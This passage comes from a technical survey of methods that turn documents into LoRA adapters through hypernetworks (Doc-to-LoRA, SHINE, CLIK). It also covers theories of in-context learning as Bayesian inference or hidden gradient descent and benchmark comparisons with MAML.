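The collection held about 3.2 million passages, most of them from educational web pages. A 12-billion-parameter model wrote ten questions for each web passage, and the model to be adapted, Gemma 2 2B, wrote the answers with the passage in its prompt. Halfway through training, the KL loss gave 0.819 of the in-context score on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, compared with 0.763 for ordinary next-token training.

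### From a document's activations to an adapter

Doc-to-LoRA uses the frozen language model itself to encode the document. Each adapter then takes shape in four steps:

1. The frozen model processes the document, and every layer produces one vector, or activation, per token.
2. For each layer, the hypernetwork starts from eight learned vectors. Cross-attention compares them with the document's activations and returns eight weighted averages. There are eight however long the document is.
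3. An output layer turns each of the eight results into one row of A and one column of B.
4. The product BA, multiplied by a learned scale, changes one MLP matrix in that layer.

The effect on an input h to that matrix is easier to see with the rows of A written as a₁ to a₈ and the columns of B as b₁ to b₈:

BAh = b₁(a₁ · h) + … + b₈(a₈ · h)

Each row measures how strongly the input resembles some pattern, and when it does, the adapter adds the matching column. A fact from the document might therefore be stored as a pattern that matches a question and a vector that pushes the model towards the answer. The same eight patterns have to serve every possible question, so the number of patterns matters. Doubling the rank to 16 raised the SQuAD score from 0.814 to 0.896 of in-context performance, but did not improve the score on ROPES, a test of applying background knowledge.

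For a long document, Doc-to-LoRA processes chunks separately and joins their adapters along the rank dimension. It stacks the A matrices on top of one another and sets the B matrices side by side. With two chunks, the product is

BA = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂

so joining the matrices is the same as adding the two changes. The hypernetwork never has to produce a larger output than it did in training. But each chunk adds eight ranks, so the complete adapter does grow with the document, unlike the fixed-size output of a basic hypernetwork. And because no chunk's adapter depends on any other chunk, the model has to connect facts from different chunks while it answers.

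### How well Doc-to-LoRA works

Charakorn and colleagues first tested whether an adapter could store one fact from a long text. They hid a sentence with a four-digit number among distracting text, then asked the adapted model for the number without showing it the text. The hypernetwork had trained on texts of 32 to 256 tokens, split into at most eight chunks. In the test, it received chunks of up to 1,024 tokens, and accuracy stayed near perfect for texts of up to about 40,000 tokens before declining gradually. Gemma with the text in its prompt failed once the text was slightly longer than its 8,000-token limit. For a 128,000-token text, answering from the prompt took more than 12 gigabytes of additional memory, compared with less than 50 megabytes for answering from the adapter.

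The test was easier than it sounds because the hypernetwork had trained on the same question, using the correct answers instead of distillation. It could therefore learn to extract the magic number and discard everything else. TTT-E2E, which failed a similar test outside its attention window, had no such training, so the two results don't show that adapters recall arbitrary details better than test-time training.

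Real documents are harder because the hypernetwork has no information about which details will matter. The table gives results on 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia passages. Each score is a fraction of the score the same model gets when the document, shortened if necessary, is in its prompt.

| Method | Score | Time to adapt | Additional memory to adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
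| Distillation on the test question itself | 0.901 | 40 s | 7.8 GB |
| Doc-to-LoRA, all layers at once | 0.857 | 0.2 s | 11.5 GB |
| Doc-to-LoRA, one layer at a time | 0.844 | 0.6 s | 3.8 GB |
| Distillation on 25 generated questions | 0.745 | 465 s | 59.9 GB |
| Distillation on 5 generated questions | 0.704 | 73 s | 79.4 GB |

The method in the top row trains on the same question the model must answer, so its score is a ceiling and the method is not a practical alternative. Doc-to-LoRA performed better than distillation done without knowing the questions in advance, and was about two thousand times as fast. Charakorn and colleagues suggest that this is because meta-training exposed Doc-to-LoRA to far more varied questions than anyone would generate for one document. They also expect distillation to overtake it when given hundreds or thousands of questions. On SQuAD, distillation with 100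 questions per passage took more than ten minutes and reached only 0.650, while Doc-to-LoRA reached 0.866.

However, the adapters hold much less of some long documents than the figure of 0.857 suggests. Gemma's own score with the document in its prompt was only 0.339 out of 1, and the model may also have learned many of the answers in pretraining. When Liu and colleagues tested a different model, Qwen3-8B, without the document, it reached 59% of its in-context score on the same benchmark but only 24% on MultiFieldQA, another set of questions about long documents. Doc-to-LoRA scored 0.481 on MultiFieldQA, slightly below the 0.528 of distillation on 25 questions, and 0.534 on QASPER, a set of questions about scientific papers.

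The mapping can also generalize from text to images. Charakorn and colleagues trained a version of the hypernetwork on activations from a model that can process images, using only text, and then gave it photographs. With the resulting adapters, the text-only Gemma identified the correct class out of ten 75% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

### Letting the layers exchange information

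In Doc-to-LoRA, the adapter for a layer depends only on the activations that enter that layer. Early layers therefore get their changes from a shallow encoding of the document, and no layer's adapter depends on the adapters for other layers. In ordinary training, by contrast, the gradient for an early layer depends on all the layers after it. SHINE, which Liu and colleagues also published in February 2026, and CLIK, which Zhong and colleagues published in October, are both designed to restore this coordination between layers.

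SHINE appends a row of learned memory tokens to the document and runs the language model over both, with a trained adapter that helps it compress. Each memory token produces a vector at every layer. Liu and colleagues choose the number of memory tokens so that these vectors contain at least as many numbers as the new adapter SHINE generates. A rank-8 adapter for Qwen3-8B takes 148 memory tokens, each producing a vector at all 36 layers. A small transformer then mixes the vectors, alternating between attention across layers and attention among the tokens of one layer. SHINE cuts the resulting vectors directly into the new adapter's A and B matrices, so it doesn't need a large output layer to produce the weights.

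The alternating scheme compares about one million pairs of vectors, while full attention among all 5,328 vectors would compare about 28 million. The hypernetwork has roughly a sixth as many weights as the model it adapts. An earlier system, Generative Adapter, would need about as many weights as the model it adapts to cover all the model's matrices, so it covers only one matrix per layer.

SHINE is first trained to reconstruct text from adapters, sometimes with the end of the text missing, using six billion tokens. It is then trained on questions and answers. On HotpotQA, where answers combine several passages, it reached an F1 of 59.0, compared with 40.8 for Generative Adapter and 68.7 for putting the text in the prompt. On SQuAD it scored 63.6, below Generative Adapter's 70.3. On 2WikiMultihopQA it scored 60.2, compared with 48.7 for putting the text in the prompt, but SHINE had been trained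 on questions from that collection and the prompted model had not.

CLIK keeps the document at full length instead of compressing it into memory tokens. It represents the adapter as a grid of blocks, and each block starts as a learned code for its layer and position. The blocks exchange information within and across layers, and cross-attention gives each block access to every token in the document. Training uses context distillation, as in Doc-to-LoRA.

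Zhong and colleagues retrained all three systems for Qwen3-4B on the same data, with adapters of the same size. The averages cover six question-answering tests in which the model was told to give only the answer.

| System | Weights in the generator | Training, GPU-hours | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No document | none | none | 16.8 |
| Doc-to-LoRA | 0.89 billion | 13,000 | 13.6 |
| SHINE | 0.48 billion | 13,600 | 21.2 |
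| SHINE, enlarged | 1.00 billion | 23,700 | 25.3 |
| CLIK, half depth | 0.51 billion | 23,500 | 23.7 |
| CLIK | 1.01 billion | 39,100 | 30.0 |
| Document in the prompt | none | none | 50.4 |

Doc-to-LoRA's average is below that of a model with no document, largely because its answers are too long. On ROPES they contained 90% of the reference words, more than CLIK's 79%, but their length reduced the F1 to 12.1. CLIK still did best on a better test of what the adapters store, which used pairs of documents that differ in one invented fact. The model had to answer the same question correctly with each document's adapter. Doc-to-LoRA did so for 23% of pairs, SHINE for 35% and CLIK for 56%, compared with 89% when the document was in the prompt.

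Zhong and colleagues credit the advantage to CLIK's architecture, since enlarging the other generators did not close the gap. However, the enlarged SHINE and the half-depth CLIK used about the same number of GPU-hours for training, and SHINE scored slightly higher on average, though it had twice as many weights. SHINE was also trained on next-token prediction and CLIK by distillation, so part of the difference may come from the loss.

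Both designs include exchange between layers, but the larger gain seems to come from generating the pieces of one layer's adapter together. When Zhong and colleagues removed the exchange between layers from CLIK, the average fell only from 30.0 to 27.6. Removing the exchange within each layer instead lowered it to 19.8, and removing both lowered it to 11.4. A version of SHINE whose attention stayed within layers learned more slowly at first but ended up about as good as the full version.

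Much of a CLIK adapter is also nearly the same for every document. Replacing the A factors of each layer's last MLP matrix with those from another document hardly changed the SQuAD score, while replacing the corresponding B factors reduced it from 46.3 to 8.1. This drop alone doesn't prove that the facts are in B, because an adapter's A and B factors are only meaningful together. Zhong and colleagues therefore trained a version, CLIK-B, that generates only those B factors for each document and shares everything else across documents. It needs 1.47 million numbers per document instead of 21.2 million and still averaged 26.4, with the least training compute of any system they compared. Outside question answering, they report that CLIK-B is substantially less accurate than the full version.

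### Where generated adapters fail

An adapter stays active whatever the user asks, so it can affect answers to unrelated questions. To test this, Charakorn and colleagues gave Doc-to-LoRA a chapter of a book and then asked SQuAD questions about other subjects. It scored 0.126, compared with 0.175 for the unadapted model with the chapter in its prompt. When a single irrelevant sentence replaced the chapter, the scores were 0.096 and 0.201. Ordinary distillation did not cause this drop. They suspect that the hypernetwork learned to treat every question as being about the document, because every question in meta-training was, and they propose adding irrelevant questions to the training data.

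Zhong and colleagues found much less damage. In all three systems, the model with an unrelated adapter still answered about 96% of the general-knowledge questions it could answer without one. But they had retrained Doc-to-LoRA with larger adapters, and they asked only questions the model could already answer. Most SQuAD questions are hard to answer without their passage, so an adapter may disrupt the model's guesses while leaving its firm knowledge intact.

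When a document contradicts what the model already knows, the model follows it less often through an adapter than in the prompt. Zhong and colleagues edited passages so that, for example, a famous landmark stood in another place. With the passage in the prompt, the model followed it 85% of the time. With adapters, it did so 56% of the time for CLIK, 39% for SHINE and 38% for Doc-to-LoRA. With Doc-to-LoRA, the model gave the original fact more often than the edited one. This matters for anyone who wants to use adapters to correct outdated information.

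SHINE also scored lower on longer texts and on texts that a language model predicts less well. It had been trained on texts of up to 1,150 tokens. When Liu and colleagues padded SQuAD passages with distracting text to an average of 2,000 tokens, SHINE's F1 fell from 63.6 to 37.5, while the prompted model's fell only from 86.8 to 84.9. A recurrent version of SHINE was trained on texts of up to 18,000 tokens, but it scored 22.0 on MultiFieldQA, compared with 49.7 for the prompted model.

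Reasoning may not carry over either. SHINE scored 25.3 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 24.7 for the model without any context and 44.5 for in-context learning. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a lack of reasoning examples in the instruction data.

Some failures depend on the model that receives the adapter. With Mistral-7B-Instruct, neither Doc-to-LoRA nor ordinary distillation did much better on long documents than the model did without the document, and Charakorn and colleagues have no explanation for this. A hypernetwork also works only for the model it was trained with, so a new model requires new meta-training. For Gemma 2 2B, meta-training took about five days on eight H200 graphics processors.

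Updating an existing adapter is harder than writing a new one. Zhong and colleagues fed CLIK its previous adapter together with the latest turn of a conversation, so that it would not have to reprocess the whole history. CLIK had no further training for this, and its SQuAD score fell from 46.3 to 25.2. It had learned to turn text into weights and had never received weights as input. Such input is also hard to interpret because many different sets of weights can represent the same adapter.

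Newer systems train for other kinds of input from the start. *Parametric Skills* (2026) builds on SHINE's pretraining to turn written descriptions of skills into adapters, and Meta-Tool applies hypernetworks to small models that call software tools. In *vSFT* (2026), the hypernetwork repeatedly updates an agent's weights based on a supervisor's spoken or written feedback while the agent is in use.

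## How does a model learn a task from its prompt, and is that hidden gradient descent?

A model's weights stay fixed when it learns a task from its prompt, so any learning must happen in its activations. Some researchers propose that these activations perform gradient descent on the examples without being programmed to. Others describe the prompt as acting like a temporary change to the weights. If either description held in general, in-context learning would be another form of the methods in the previous two sections.

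The evidence on whether in-context learning is hidden gradient descent depends on how the model acquired the ability. Some models are trained only to learn from examples in their prompts, whereas language models acquire the ability while learning to predict text.

### Training a model to learn from examples

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained transformers from scratch on invented functions. For each training prompt, they drew a random linear function of 20 variables and listed random inputs with their outputs. After each example, the model predicted the output for the next input, and training reduced the squared error of these predictions. The model had 9.5 million parameters and was not trained on any text.

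Twenty examples are enough to determine a linear function of 20 inputs, so least squares, the standard way to fit one, makes no error after that. On a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1, the transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. It could not have done this by remembering functions from training, because even the closest of the 32 million it saw would give an error of about 0.2 on a new function. Garg and colleagues trained models the same way on other kinds of function. One learned small decision trees from 100 examples more accurately than standard tree-fitting algorithms did.

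A year earlier, Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021) had worked out what this kind of training converges to. Their paper, *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, introduced the prior-data fitted network, a transformer that trains on artificial datasets. The designer writes a program that generates random tasks, and this program acts as the prior, a statement of which tasks are likely. Training repeatedly draws a dataset, hides one answer y, and minimises the average of

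−log q(y | x, D)

where q(y | x, D) is the probability that the network gives to the hidden answer, x is the query and D is the rest of the dataset.

To find the best possible q, hold D and x fixed. The prior then determines how likely each answer is. Statisticians call this distribution, p(y | x, D), the posterior predictive. It averages the predictions of all the tasks that the prior could generate, giving more weight to tasks that are likely in the light of D. For this D and x, the average loss is

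−Σ p(y | x, D) log q(y | x, D) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

The sum runs over all possible answers. H(p), the entropy of p, does not depend on the network, and the KL divergence is zero only when q equals p. The loss is therefore lowest when the network outputs the exact posterior predictive for every dataset and query. Training requires only samples from the prior, so there is no need to calculate the posterior predictive, which is impractical for most priors.

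For the noisy lines from the first section, for example, with support points (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a query at x = 3, the ideal network outputs a normal distribution with mean 5.5 and variance 2.5. Noise contributes 1 to the variance, and the remaining uncertainty about the slope contributes 1.5. A network trained on squared error, like those of Garg and colleagues, would output only the mean.

The proof assumes that the network can represent the posterior predictive and that training finds it. Müller and colleagues checked this on Gaussian processes, which are priors over functions with a known exact solution. The network's predictions and confidence intervals were nearly identical to the exact ones. For a more complicated prior with no exact solution, the network was more accurate than two standard approximations and more than 200 times as fast as either.

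Later work has extended these checks. *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference in Context?* (2025) trains a transformer to draw samples of a model's hidden variables instead of only predicting outputs. The samples closely resemble those from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, an established sampling method. In *Universal priors* (2026), a trained transformer came close to the exact Bayes estimator for its training prior when that estimator was easy to compute.

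Prior-data fitted networks are Bayesian only with respect to the prior they were trained on. Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested TabPFN, the best-known of these networks for tables, and found that a Gaussian process could beat it by a wide margin when the process's built-in assumptions suited the function.

### How language models acquire the ability

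GPT-3 had no training of this kind. Its training text was mostly articles, books and conversations, with some lists of questions and answers. The algebra above still applies if the text so far replaces D and x, and the next token replaces y. The loss is lowest when the model outputs the true distribution of the next token given everything before it. If the text depends on something hidden, such as its topic or the task its writer was doing, the model has to infer it to predict well. Xie and colleagues (2021) explained in-context learning this way, as implicit Bayesian inference about a hidden concept.

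This argument describes the best possible model of the training text. A prompt with eight labelled headlines is unlike most web pages, so a model could predict web pages very well and still handle such prompts badly. To explain why real models handle them well, researchers have studied the circuits that form during training and the data that cause them to form.

Olsson and colleagues (2022) identified a simple circuit called an induction head, which continues a pattern that has appeared before. Suppose a prompt reads "zub 4, kel 7, zub", with each word and number a single token:

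1. In an early layer, an attention head copies information about each token into the vector of the token after it. The vector for "4" now records that "zub" came just before.
2. In a later layer, the query vector of the final "zub" matches keys that record a preceding "zub". Most of the attention goes to "4", and the head raises the probability that "4" comes next.

The circuit works on invented words, so it does not depend on stored facts. Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form during a short period early in training, when models also become much better at using earlier text. In small attention-only models, they showed that the heads cause much of this improvement. Their evidence for larger models was mostly correlational.

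Whether a model learns from context depends on its training data. Chan and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on sequences of labelled handwritten characters. A model could label a character by using the examples in the sequence or by recalling a label memorised during training. In-context learning appeared when the data included many rare characters and were bursty, meaning that a character occurred several times in one sequence and then not again for a long while. Natural text has both properties. For example, a surname may appear many times in one news story and not at all in the next thousand.

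The ability can also disappear with longer training. Singh and colleagues (2023) found that similar models gradually went back to using memorised labels, even as the training loss kept falling. Singh and colleagues (2025) found that the models end up with a hybrid strategy, using memorised labels but only those that also appear in the prompt. This strategy shares parts of its circuit with in-context learning, so as it slowly develops, it first helps in-context learning emerge and later displaces it. They also found a setup in which in-context learning lasted. All these models were small and trained on artificial data, so it is uncertain how much of this happens in large language models.

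### One attention layer can take one gradient step

In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) constructed weights that make an attention layer do exactly what a gradient step does. The layer uses linear attention, which leaves out the step that turns the scores into fractions adding up to one. Its output for a token is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by the dot product of its key and the token's query.

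Suppose the task is to fit a linear model y = Wx to N support examples, starting from W₀. With step size η and the mean of half the squared error as the loss, one gradient step changes W by

ΔW = −(η/N) Σ (W₀xᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢᵀ

and so changes the prediction for a query x by

ΔWx = −(η/N) Σ (W₀xᵢ − yᵢ)(xᵢ · x)

The second formula has the form of linear attention, with the error W₀xᵢ − yᵢ on each example as the value, xᵢ as the key, and x as the query vector. If every token holds an input and its output side by side, simple matrices can produce all three. The query token starts with −W₀x in its output slot, and the layer adds −ΔWx. Reversing the sign of the sum gives the new prediction, (W₀ + ΔW)x.

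The one-weight example illustrates how the layer works. It starts at w = 1, with support points (1, 2) and (2, 4), a step size of 0.2, and a query at x = 3.

| Support point | Value (error at w = 1) | Key × query | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | −1 | 3 | −3 |
| (2, 4) | −2 | 6 | −12 |

The products add up to −15, and multiplying by η/N = 0.1 gives −1.5. The query's slot therefore goes from −3 to −4.5, and the prediction is 4.5, the same as MAML's after one step.

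The layer also changes the support tokens, lowering their target outputs from 2 and 4 to 1.5 and 3. The starting weight stays fixed in the layer's matrices, but moving the targets towards its predictions leaves the same errors as updating the weight to bring its predictions closer to the original targets. A second identical layer computes errors of −0.5 and −1, adds −0.75 to the query's slot, and brings the prediction to 5.25, which is MAML's answer after two steps. A stack of such layers can therefore take one gradient step per layer in a single pass over the prompt.

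Training does find these weights, at least for a single layer. Von Oswald and colleagues trained one linear attention layer on random linear functions of ten inputs, and its predictions were almost identical to those of one gradient step. After a correction for scale, its weights visibly matched the constructed ones, and a layer that used the average of the two sets did equally well. The trained layer also got worse at the same rate as gradient descent when the inputs were larger than in training. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) explains this result by proving that, on random linear regression data, one gradient step gives the lowest loss such a layer can reach.

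However, a model doesn't learn much from one gradient step. Garg and colleagues tested a simple baseline that averages yᵢxᵢ over the examples, which amounts to one gradient step from zero. It did far worse than their 12-layer transformer.

Deeper models also do better than ordinary gradient descent with one step per layer. When von Oswald and colleagues trained linear attention models with two and five layers, the closest match was a variant of gradient descent that also multiplies the inputs at each step by I − γXXᵀ, where X holds the support inputs and γ is a tuned number. This shrinks the directions in which the inputs vary most, so gradient descent converges faster. The five-layer model's predictions matched this variant almost perfectly, but averaging its weights with the constructed ones lowered accuracy, which had not happened with one layer. The evidence that it uses this algorithm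 internally is therefore weaker than for the one-layer model.

Standard transformers differ from these models in both their attention and their prompt format. A single layer of ordinary softmax attention could not match a gradient step, although two attention heads can approximate one by cancelling the unwanted part of each other's scores. Ordinary prompts also put inputs and outputs in separate tokens. With such prompts, a two-layer model matched one gradient step rather than two. Just before its performance jumped, its first layer began to copy information between neighbouring tokens, as an induction head's first layer does. This apparently joined each input to its output so the second layer could take the gradient step.

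Fitting curved functions requires an MLP layer before the attention layer. On sine waves, the two layers trained together behaved much like a network that learns good features in meta-training and then takes one gradient step on its last layer. This is close to ANIL, the version of MAML that adapts only the last layer.

### A prompt as a change of weights

Linear attention also has an exact connection to hypernetworks. Its output can be regrouped:

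Σ vᵢ(kᵢ · q) = (Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ) q

The matrix in brackets depends only on the support set's keys and values, and its size doesn't depend on the length of the prompt. The layer could compute it once, discard the examples and multiply every later query vector by it. In effect, the layer builds a small weight matrix from the prompt, as in Schmidhuber's fast weights. Schlag and colleagues (2021) showed that linear attention and fast weights are equivalent.

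Softmax attention does not allow this regrouping, because it divides by a total that depends on the query. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, derived an identity that covers it too. In a transformer, an MLP layer follows each attention layer. Let W be the MLP's first weight matrix, a the attention output for the current token without the context, and a + δ the output with it. The context then has the same effect as adding ΔW to the weights:

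W(a + δ) = (W + ΔW)a, where ΔW = Wδaᵀ / ‖a‖²

Multiplying ΔW by the vector a cancels the denominator and leaves Wδ, which is exactly what the context contributed. ΔW is a column times a row, so it has rank one, the lowest rank a LoRA adapter can have. Blocks with skip connections, which real transformers have, also need a change to a bias vector. In a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression, the two ways of computing the output agreed to within about a millionth.

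The identity is so general that it explains little about learning. It holds for a network with random weights and for a prompt with no examples in it, because δ is whatever difference the context makes. Dherin and colleagues also rewrite the changes that successive prompt tokens make as steps of gradient descent, but they point out that any series of additions to a matrix can take this form if the loss is chosen to fit.

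Their comparison with fine-tuning is more informative. They gave a transformer trained on linear regression the same examples both in its prompt and as data for gradient steps on its MLP weights. The implicit weight changes from the prompt and the real ones from the gradient steps reduced test error at similar rates and pointed in similar directions.

A prompt's implicit weight change is different for every query, since both a and δ depend on the current token. In general, then, no single adapter can reproduce a prompt exactly. Dherin and colleagues approximated the prompt by fitting one fixed matrix to the weight changes for up to 100 sample queries. In a one-layer transformer trained on linear regression, this matrix also worked well for new queries once the sample was large enough. Doc-to-LoRA and similar systems have to find such an approximation for a whole language model, so part of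 their disadvantage against prompting may be unavoidable.

*A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the identity to other token positions and to stacked blocks. The change to the weights still has rank one. The paper leaves models trained on language to future work.

Schug and colleagues (2024) found a different hypernetwork inside attention. Most attention layers have several heads that work in parallel, each with its own value matrix V and output matrix O. If head h gives token j the attention score sₕⱼ, the token's total contribution to the output is

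Σₕ sₕⱼ OₕVₕxⱼ = (Σₕ sₕⱼ OₕVₕ) xⱼ

The sum in brackets is a weight matrix that the layer makes by mixing a few fixed matrices in proportion to the attention scores. Each pair of tokens gets its own mixture. In models trained on abstract reasoning puzzles, Schug and colleagues could predict from the scores which operation the model was performing, even in combinations of operations absent from its training data. This suggests that trained models make some use of this structure.

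### Are the three methods one?

Even together, these results do not show that MAML, hypernetworks and in-context learning are the same method in different notation, because each result holds only under certain conditions.

| Result | Kind of attention | Needs special weights? | One weight change for all queries? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A layer takes a gradient step (von Oswald and colleagues) | Linear | Yes | Yes |
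| The prompt writes a matrix (Schlag and colleagues) | Linear | No | Yes |
| Context acts as a rank-one change (Dherin and colleagues) | Any | No | No |
| Scores mix fixed matrices (Schug and colleagues) | Multi-head | No | No |

Only the result in the top row identifies a learning algorithm, and it requires special weights. The other results hold for any weights, including those of models that cannot learn anything from a prompt. Yao and colleagues come closest to a general theory. They prove that adapting parameters and routing information from the context both amount to kernel ridge regression, which fits a linear model to fixed features and penalises large weights. But a transformer's features are not fixed, since every layer changes them according to the context.

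Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) raised the main objections in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* They distinguish the claim that some weights make in-context learning equal to gradient descent from the claim that ordinary pretraining produces such weights. The constructions prove only the first claim. The trained models in those papers don't settle the second, because they were trained on the same kind of task they were tested on.

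Shen and colleagues then compared the two processes in LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters. They took one to eight labelled examples from each of four text-classification datasets and either put them in the prompt or fine-tuned the model on them. With four examples from a news-topic dataset, the model's most likely next tokens differed more between prompting and fine-tuning than between two prompts with the same examples in different orders. After fine-tuning on eight examples, the model labelled 42% of the news stories correctly. It needed 512 examples to reach 69%, which was comparable to prompting with far fewer.

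Gradient descent on a whole batch gives the same result whatever the order of the examples, but LLaMA's answers change when the examples in its prompt are reordered. This rules out an exact equivalence with batch gradient descent. LLaMA's answers also changed more than the results of SGD and Adam, two training methods that can depend on order. In prior-data fitted networks, the order of the support examples cannot matter because Müller and colleagues left out all information about position.

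Some of the other objections are weaker. Shen and colleagues calculate that the constructed key and query matrices would be more than 99.99% zeros at LLaMA's size, while the real ones contain far fewer. But von Oswald and colleagues had noted that only certain products of their matrices need to match the construction, and rotating all the token vectors would fill in the zeros without changing what the layer computes.

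The fine-tuning comparison is also indirect. Shen and colleagues trained LLaMA's actual weights for 200 passes over a few examples, enough for it to overfit. Hidden gradient descent would instead take a few steps on a small implicit model. They also tried updating only the value matrix of a single layer, guessing that the implicit model might be there, and found a similar gap. But they could not test every possibility.

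They suggest that the model mostly recognises the task from the examples and then relies on what it learned about that task in training. This would explain why a few examples are enough for familiar tasks like sorting news, but it could not explain how the models of Garg and colleagues fit functions far from any in their training. The suggestion and the Garg result can both be true, because "in-context learning" covers both kinds of behaviour.

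More recent evidence supports a looser version of the gradient-descent idea, in which each layer improves on the previous layer's answer. In *Is One Layer Enough?*, Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026) studied six transformers that learn from tables in their input, including three versions of TabPFN. Neighbouring layers often did overlapping work, and the gap between the classes generally widened with depth. They also trained a model that applies a single layer repeatedly. It performed about as well as a six-layer model while using 20% as many parameters. Repeated gradient steps would produce this pattern, but so would any other method that improves an answer in stages. Like the regression models, these networks were trained specifically to learn from examples, so it remains unclear whether the results apply to language models.

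Even where a transformer could imitate gradient descent, it has access to more information than the gradient. Mittal and colleagues point out that different datasets can produce the same gradient. At w = 1, the support points (1, 2) and (2, 4) give a gradient of −2.5, and so do two points that both lie at (1, 3.5). The ideal slopes are 1.83 for the first pair and 2.67 for the second. A method that received only this gradient would have to give the same answer for both pairs, while a hypernetwork or an in-context learner receives the points themselves. The improved gradient descent in von Oswald and colleagues' deeper models also uses the support inputs directly.

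Gradients taken at several weights recover some of the information that a single gradient loses. Mittal and colleagues trained transformers to produce the weights of a linear model in a series of steps, giving them either gradients or the examples. On linear regression with 100 inputs, the error after one step was 51.3 with gradients and 16.3 with examples. After ten steps, the errors were 0.5 and 0.3, respectively.

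However, a model given examples can do worse than one given gradients, even though the examples contain more information. Among models trained on tasks from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the one that received gradients misclassified 14.7% of images from CIFAR-10, another collection, after ten steps, while the one that received examples misclassified 28.8%. Mittal and colleagues suggest that when a model has many weights to find, they are harder to infer from examples, and gradients give a more reliable search direction.

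## Which method wins when they are tried on the same tasks?

Experiments that set MAML, a hypernetwork and in-context learning side by side are rare, and most of them leave one of the three out. The widest comparison comes from Howell (2026), in *Model of Models*, who tried a hypernetwork on six kinds of task. In most of them, a small network called a specialist answers the queries. The hypernetwork writes either all of the specialist's weights or only a scale and a shift for each layer. Its rivals change from task to task:

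| Task | What the hypernetwork competes with |
|---|---|
| Sine waves | MAML |
| Drawing shapes | Two transformers that generate the points |
| Blood tests and gene activity | TabPFN, an in-context transformer, a classifier fitted to each task |
| Controlling a simulated runner | A policy that receives a task code as extra input |
| Continuing text | In-context learning, a LoRA adapter trained on each document |
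| Grid puzzles | Nothing |

MAML takes part only in the sine-wave test. All the models are small, and the largest language model has 15 million parameters.

### Simple functions

Finn and colleagues used sine waves to test MAML in 2017, and later papers also used them as a first test. Each task is a wave with its own height and horizontal shift, and the support set is ten points on it. In Howell's version, MAML had a mean squared error of 0.171 after five gradient steps, while the hypernetwork had an error of 0.0004 with no gradient steps.

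Part of the gap is because the hypernetwork had trained on 7.7 million tasks and MAML on 1.75 million. When both had trained on 1.75 million tasks, the hypernetwork's error was 0.0050, still 34 times smaller than MAML's.

Some of the hypernetwork's advantage may come from its size, which matching the number of tasks does not correct for. MAML can store what it has learned about waves only in the starting values of the specialist's 1,761 weights. The hypernetwork has many more weights of its own. Its encoder is 128 numbers wide, so a single layer from there to the specialist's weights would need about 225,000 weights.

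The hypernetwork does use its ten points. When Howell gave it points from a different wave, the error rose to 5.97, which is worse than the 4.14 from always predicting the average. The error also fell as the support set grew, from 1.84 with one point to 0.31 with two, 0.06 with three and 0.004 with five. A wave has two unknowns, so a network that works them out from noiseless points should improve sharply once it has about two points.

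Linear functions give a similar result. Mittal and colleagues tested the methods on random linear functions of 100 inputs. MAML's loss was 44.7 after 100 gradient steps, and Adam reached 112 from a random start. A transformer that outputs the coefficients directly reached about 16 in one pass, in an eighth of the time. No single starting point can be close to every linear function of 100 inputs, so MAML could learn little in advance. The transformer could learn a general procedure for computing coefficients from examples.

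In the drawing test, a system receives 12 noisy points on a curve such as a circle or a spiral and has to continue it. The hypernetwork writes a network that gives the position of any point along the curve. Its error was 0.0018, about as low as the noise allowed. A transformer that draws all the points at once scored 0.0021, and one that draws them one after another scored 0.0041. For 256 shapes, the hypernetwork took 10 milliseconds, the first transformer 31 and the second 625. Howell attributes most of the sixtyfold difference between the fastest and slowest to drawing in parallel, which does not require a hypernetwork. The hypernetwork's own contribution is a small network for each shape, made up of 132 to about 1,700 numbers. Together, these networks can redraw all 256 shapes in 0.9 milliseconds.

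These programs can also be blended. Averaging the weights for two shapes gave a curve close to the shape halfway between them, with an error of 0.061. The error was 0.323 when the curve was compared with the halfway shape of an unrelated pair. Howell calls this observation speculative because it covers only artificial curves with a few parameters.

### Waves unlike the training waves

All the training waves had the same frequency and heights between 0.1 and 5. Howell then tested taller waves and faster ones.

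| Test waves | Hypernetwork | MAML, 5 steps | MAML, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.0003 | 0.125 | 0.092 |
| Height 5 to 6 | 0.0030 | 0.744 | 0.516 |
| Height 6 to 7 | 0.0232 | 1.859 | diverged |
| Frequency 1.2 to 1.5 times as high | 3.80 | 1.78 | not given |
| Frequency 1.5 to 2 times as high | 8.22 | 3.74 | not given |

The hypernetwork handled taller waves well, while MAML became unstable. Howell attributes this to MAML's fixed learning rate: taller waves produce larger errors and therefore larger gradients, so the updates overshoot. If so, the divergence is partly due to tuning, and a lower learning rate might prevent the worst of it.

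On faster waves the order reverses and MAML does better. Neither method is usable there, since always answering zero would give an error of about 4, and the hypernetwork's error on the fastest waves was about twice that. The hypernetwork has learned to produce only one kind of curve, and it produces one even when none fits. MAML's gradient steps still reduce the error on whatever ten points it receives.

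### Tables

In-context learning and hypernetworks can be compared most fairly on tables, because researchers have trained both kinds of model on the same artificial tables. TabPFN, the prior-data fitted network for tables, predicts from the labelled rows in its input. *MotherNet* (Andreas Müller, Curino and Ramakrishnan, 2023) turned TabPFN's design into a hypernetwork. (Samuel Müller, who introduced prior-data fitted networks, is a different researcher.) MotherNet reads the labelled rows with a transformer like TabPFN's, averages the results for each class, and expands them into 25,738 numbers. Together with some fixed matrices from meta-training, these numbers define a classifier with two hidden layers, which no longer needs the labelled rows to make predictions.

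The test used 30 real datasets with fewer than 2,000 rows each. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

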